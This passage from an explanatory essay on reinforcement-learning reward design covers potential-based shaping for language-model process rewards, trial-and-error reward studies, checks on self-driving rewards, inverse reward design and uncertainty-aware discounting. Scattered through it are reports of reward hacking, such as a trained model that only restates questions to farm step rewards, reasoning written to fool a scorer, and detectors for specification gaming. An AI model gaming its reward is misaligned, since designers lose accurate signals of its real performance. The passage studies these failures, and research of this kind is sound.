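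Suppose the prover succeeds half the time from the question alone. One response takes a useful step that raises the prover's chance of success to 0.8, then answers correctly. Another restates the question four times, which leaves the chance at 0.5, then answers incorrectly. The final step of a response scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

| Extra reward for the whole response | Useful step, correct answer | Four restatements, wrong answer |
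|---|---|---|
| Sum of the chances after each step | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lowest chance after any step | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum of the changes in the chance | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the first scheme scores the wrong answer higher. Setlur and colleagues saw this failure in practice. When they used a strong prover's chances of success as step rewards, the trained model only rephrased the question.

The changes cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Write $p_t$ for the prover's chance of success after t steps, and let $p_H$ be 1 or 0 once the answer is complete. If the step rewards have weight α, the total reward is

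$$p_H + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{H}(p_t - p_{t-1}) = (1 + \alpha)\,p_H - \alpha\,p_0$$

Since $p_0$ depends only on the question, this total ranks responses by whether they are correct, regardless of the prover's mistakes along the way.

In training, however, Setlur and colleagues leave the changes at later steps out of this sum. They credit each step with the trained model's chance of success after it, plus α times the change in the prover's chance at that step. Including the later changes would make the average update the same as with the final reward alone, apart from its size, so the prover would not change the direction of learning. Leaving them out makes the prover useful but loses the guarantee. For example, a step might raise the trained model's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 but lower the prover's from 0.5 to 0.3. With α = 1, its credit is 0.4, while restating the question gets 0.5.

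The prover must therefore distinguish good steps from bad ones without disagreeing too much with the model in training. A prover that takes the best of several attempts can do this. If the model has a 10 percent chance of success after one step and 20 percent after another, a prover with four attempts succeeds 34 and 59 percent of the time. With 32 attempts, it succeeds 97 and 99.9 percent of the time, so the difference almost disappears. In the 2024 experiments, training with these step rewards improved accuracy by more than 6 percent over final rewards alone and required five to six times fewer samples.

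### Explicit potentials in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply the 1999 theorem directly to language models. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lets the potential depend on the whole history of an interaction, and proves that the best actions stay the same under the usual conditions on the discount factor and the final potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a policy to control the software around a language model, proves a similar result. The paper also shows that rewards for particular patterns of action can change the best policy. But its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the final result.

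Other papers use the theorem to guide design. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises along a proof while its steps are valid and collapses at the first error. The paper claims no formal guarantee because the true value of a partial proof is unknown. *TACO* (2026), on training models to use tools, writes its step reward as a difference in potential with γ = 1. It also does not claim that the guarantee holds in training, partly because it applies the reward to whole responses under GRPO.

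Exact potential-based shaping has no effect on a method that scores whole responses. With a final potential of zero and no discounting, every response to the same question receives the same extra reward, −Φ(question). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the extra reward cancels out. A potential can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. Step rewards that change the relative scores of whole responses also change the task.

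*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the score of the reasoning so far as a potential, with a score of zero for the question alone. The differences between successive scores add up to the score of the finished response, and the paper claims that the optimal policy is unchanged. But the final potential isn't zero, so the total varies between responses and can change which policy is optimal. Grześ identified this error in tasks with several endings. A model could earn more by writing reasoning that the scorer overrates.

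Even a correctly built potential function would not remove the hacks in the coding experiments, nor would it have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling.

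## What can a designer do about a reward that is probably wrong?

Most designers write a reward function by trial and error. They pick some numbers, train an agent, watch what it does, and change the numbers until it behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way. Trial and error catches blatant failures, such as a boat going in circles. But the designer tests the reward with only one learning algorithm in a few environments, and it may not work with others.

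### Rewards tuned to one learner

Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. A designer can instead choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

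The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and scored them on the true reward. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the experiment. The ranking of the reward functions under one setting barely predicted their ranking under another. For discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over all of training, agents using it collected about 94,000 points of true reward at γ = 0.8 but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

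Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward function the participant had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants this test applied to, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. One of them rejected a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and chose one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. But the participant might never have intended to use that algorithm, so the test shows that reward functions transfer badly between algorithms, without showing that people chose badly for their own set-up.

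More seriously, 16 of the 30 submitted rewards had the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout of the grid, a problem no learning algorithm can fix. 25 of the rewards were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants had graded each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these sensible-looking grades is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is 9 steps away, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. On a lucky trip, the agent walks 9 steps to the food at 0.3 each, eats for about 10 steps at 1 each until it gets thirsty, and walks 9 steps back at −1 each. It earns 3.7 points in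 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it keeps drinking instead, it earns about 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

Of the participants, 97 percent added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward alone. The study covers only one simple task, so the percentages may not carry over to others. Mistakes are probably more common in tasks where the designer can't list every state.

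### Eight checks on a written reward

A designer can find some errors with arithmetic alone. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

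| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | Yes in at least 13 of 19 papers, for example to stay in the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Does the trained agent use a loophole? | One racing agent kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
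| Is anything important missing? | Not counted; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count anything twice? | Not counted; a collision penalty and a repair bill may charge for the same damage |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Is the description of the task complete? | Yes in 1 of 10 papers |

Making the hints potential-based is one way to pass the first check. The designer can apply the second by comparing a car that crashes halfway along its route with one that never leaves its parking space. In one paper, the reward was 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, with a penalty of 2 for moving fully into the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Over a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway gets 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501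 points, while the parked car gets 0.

The third check measures how much risk the reward accepts. It looks for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Another paper trained a car to cross intersections. The car lost 0.01 points for each step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and gained 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway is worth −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 on each of 100 steps and gets −1. Therefore

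$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

Under this reward, driving is better than waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. The reward was one of only two that had passed the second check. The same paper set a 60-second time limit at intersections with a blocked view, which would lower the return from waiting to −3 and raise the acceptable crash rate to about one in three.

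The designer can also use the equation to choose the penalty. To make waiting better whenever the car crashes more than once in 10,000 crossings, the collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 points instead of 10. An agent that is still learning to drive might respond to such a penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

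They also suggest expressing everything in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights for outcomes such as delay, fuel use and injury. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. But prices alone don't make a reward correct. If a car earns money in proportion to the distance covered, dropping every passenger halfway pays as much as completing half the trips and cancelling the rest. The researchers would much rather use the second service.

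The checks assume that people agree about which of two runs is better. They work well for gross errors, since nobody wants a crash, but a reward can pass all eight and still be wrong in a situation nobody thought to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and considers it impractical to check by hand for every behaviour a reward might accidentally encourage. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses comparisons of runs to score how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the score can mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

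### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a careful designer only checks a reward in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. This evidence is good for the environments the designer had in mind and weak elsewhere.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay on dirt paths rather than grass. She forgets about lava because there isn't any where she tests the robot. Her reward function therefore doesn't penalize lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

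The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava the robot crosses. Write w for a candidate set of true weights and φ̃ for the average feature counts of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability of each candidate is then

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

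P(w) is the probability of candidate w before seeing the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The numerator is large if the written reward leads to behaviour that earns a high reward under w. Z(w) is the sum of the same expression over all the rewards the designer could have written, so giving every behaviour a high reward doesn't make a candidate more probable.

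Suppose that in the training environment the robot can cross 4 squares of dirt or take a shortcut over 2 squares of grass. The written reward is −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, so the dirt route is worth −4, the grass route is worth −6, and the robot takes the dirt. To keep the sum short, let β be 1 and suppose the designer could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. If the true weight of grass is −3, the chance that she writes the reward leading to the dirt is

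$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.88$$

If the true weight of grass is −1, the grass route is worth −2 and the same calculation gives 0.12. If both weights were equally likely at first, the reward she wrote raises the probability that grass is as bad as she wrote to 88 percent.

For lava, suppose the candidates are −10 and +10 per square, again with even odds. Neither route contains lava, so its weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula and the odds stay even, as they should for something the designer didn't test.

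In a new environment, the robot can cross 2 squares of lava or go around over 6 squares of dirt. The written reward gives 0 for the lava and −6 for the detour, so a robot that maximizes it crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the candidate reward functions does the same, because the lava values of +20 and −20 average to 0. To benefit from the uncertainty, the robot has to plan cautiously, for instance by choosing the route with the best worst case. In the worst case the lava is worth −20 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the detour.

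The same approach can prevent some reward hacking. In another test, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings of the terrain during training, and the written reward could rely on either. In the new environment, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the written reward literally might head for these squares. But rewards based on either sensor explained the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

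Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a harder version in which the robot had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. When the reward was defined directly in terms of these measurements, the cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. These tests used grid worlds and a program generated the rewards, so they did not include mistakes made by human designers.

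Caution also makes the robot miss opportunities. If the unfamiliar squares held gold instead of lava, the robot would still avoid them, because the numbers in the example would be the same. Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point is. If the designer measures every option against a reference option, the reference is always worth zero, and the robot chooses it unless another option is better under every candidate reward. In the researchers' tests, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference point.

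The method also needs its candidate rewards to include one close to the true reward. It cannot help if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, or if the written reward already fails in the training environment. Booth and colleagues' results partly support its main assumption, since many more rewards worked in the easy layouts than in the hard ones. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts. People who grade states one at a time also make systematic errors, which the formula does not model.

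Later work looked for ways to get better evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had people write a separate reward for each environment and combined the results into a distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that would expose a fault in the reward, so that the designer can correct it early. In one such environment, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, although the road was easy by a simple measure of difficulty. Those experiments used a simulated designer, and real designers may give less consistent corrections.

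### Learning the reward from behaviour

As a shortcut in their calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot work out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then treat that behaviour as expert demonstrations and infer the reward from them. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early account of it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The method is attractive when a task, such as driving, is easier to do than to describe.

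In its simplest form, the method looks for a reward function R under which the demonstrated policy π is optimal. In every state, the demonstrated action must be at least as good as any other:

$$Q^*_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^*_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because every Q-value is then zero and every policy is optimal. Such a reward gives no information about what the demonstrator wanted. It is not the only unwanted solution. If a policy is optimal under two different rewards, it is also optimal under their sum, because no other policy earns a higher return under either one.

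To choose among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, Ng and Russell favoured those under which the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. These criteria usually rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but they come from the researchers, not the demonstrations.

Later methods assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. This also counts against the zero reward, which would make every action equally likely. Under the zero reward, the chance that a demonstrator in the corridor steps right from position 4 on 20 separate runs is about one in a million. With 10 points at the goal and β = 1, each step right has a probability of 0.87, so the chance of all 20 is about 6 percent. But shaping doesn't change a Boltzmann-rational policy, so even these methods can't identify a single reward.

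The remaining ambiguity may do no harm while the agent stays where the demonstrations took place, but it becomes a problem when a designer moves the reward to a new environment. Suppose a delivery driver always takes a short main road instead of a long back road. A reward that penalises distance would explain this, and so would one that penalises back roads. In a second town where the back road is shorter, the two rewards favour different routes, and no number of further deliveries in the first town would show which is right. Demonstrations in both towns would settle this, but not whether to take a toll bridge in a third. A learned reward can also fail without a change of environment. In the simulated maze that Gleave and colleagues used, some learned rewards failed as soon as a new agent trained on them.

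Inverse reinforcement learning also depends on a correct model of how well people act. A driver who misses a turn by mistake can look like one who prefers the longer route. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can measure a learned reward's accuracy without knowing the true reward. They recommend checking learned rewards the same way as written ones, so the designer would at least notice if a crash scored higher than a parked car.

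### Discounting uncertain rewards

A designer with a doubtful reward can also limit how hard the agent pursues it, for instance by keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour or by stopping training early. A method from April 2026 does this selectively, by reducing the value of actions whose rewards seem unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

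$$J(s, a) = \frac{\mu(s, a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s, a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s, a)\big)}$$

The agent learns several separate estimates of each Q-value. Their average is μ, and their standard deviation, σₘ, tends to be large where the agent has little experience. σₕ is the standard deviation of the rewards that different human annotators would give. λ sets the strength of the discount, and α and β weight the two kinds of uncertainty.

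Suppose one action has an estimated value of 8 and a combined uncertainty of 3, while another has a value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, their scores are 8/4 = 2 and 5/1.5 ≈ 3.3, so the agent takes the second action.

The main tests used small grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave 4 points each time the agent entered them. Three simulated annotators supplied the ratings. On a 10 × 10 grid, a standard deep Q-learning agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 runs of training, compared with 274 times for the new method, a 93.6 percent reduction. However, the new agent's average reward was only 1.23. Singha attributes this to avoiding the traps, but an agent that reliably reached a goal worth 10 points should have done better. The low trap count doesn't show that the agent learned to reach the goal, since an agent that stood still would also avoid traps.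 The paper also reports only 10 trap visits for the method in another comparison on a grid of the same size, so the exact figures are hard to rely on.

The formula also has a problem with negative values, because it shrinks uncertain penalties as well as uncertain rewards. Suppose crossing lava has an estimated value of −10 with an uncertainty of 4, and a detour has a value of −5 with none. With λ = 1, the scores are −2 and −5, so the agent crosses the lava. Singha's proof that the score penalises uncertainty assumes positive values. A separate proof that learning converges treats the discount as fixed, although the disagreement between the estimates changes as the agent learns.

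Above all, the method assumes that the reward is badly wrong only where the estimates or the annotators disagree. If several people had judged the robot hand through the same camera, they would probably all have thought it was grasping the object. Their agreement would have made the faulty reward look reliable, and the agent would have pursued it at nearly full strength.

Other researchers try to catch reward hacking while it is happening. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six automatic detectors and compares them with experts' labels on 2,156 runs. The detectors found 81.7 percent of the cases the experts had identified, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. In controlled tests, the accompanying countermeasures cut hacking by up to 54.6 percent but lowered performance by 9.1 percent. The detector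 for specification gaming compares the proxy reward with the true objective, so the designer needs some way to measure the true objective during training, even if that measurement is too slow or expensive to train on.
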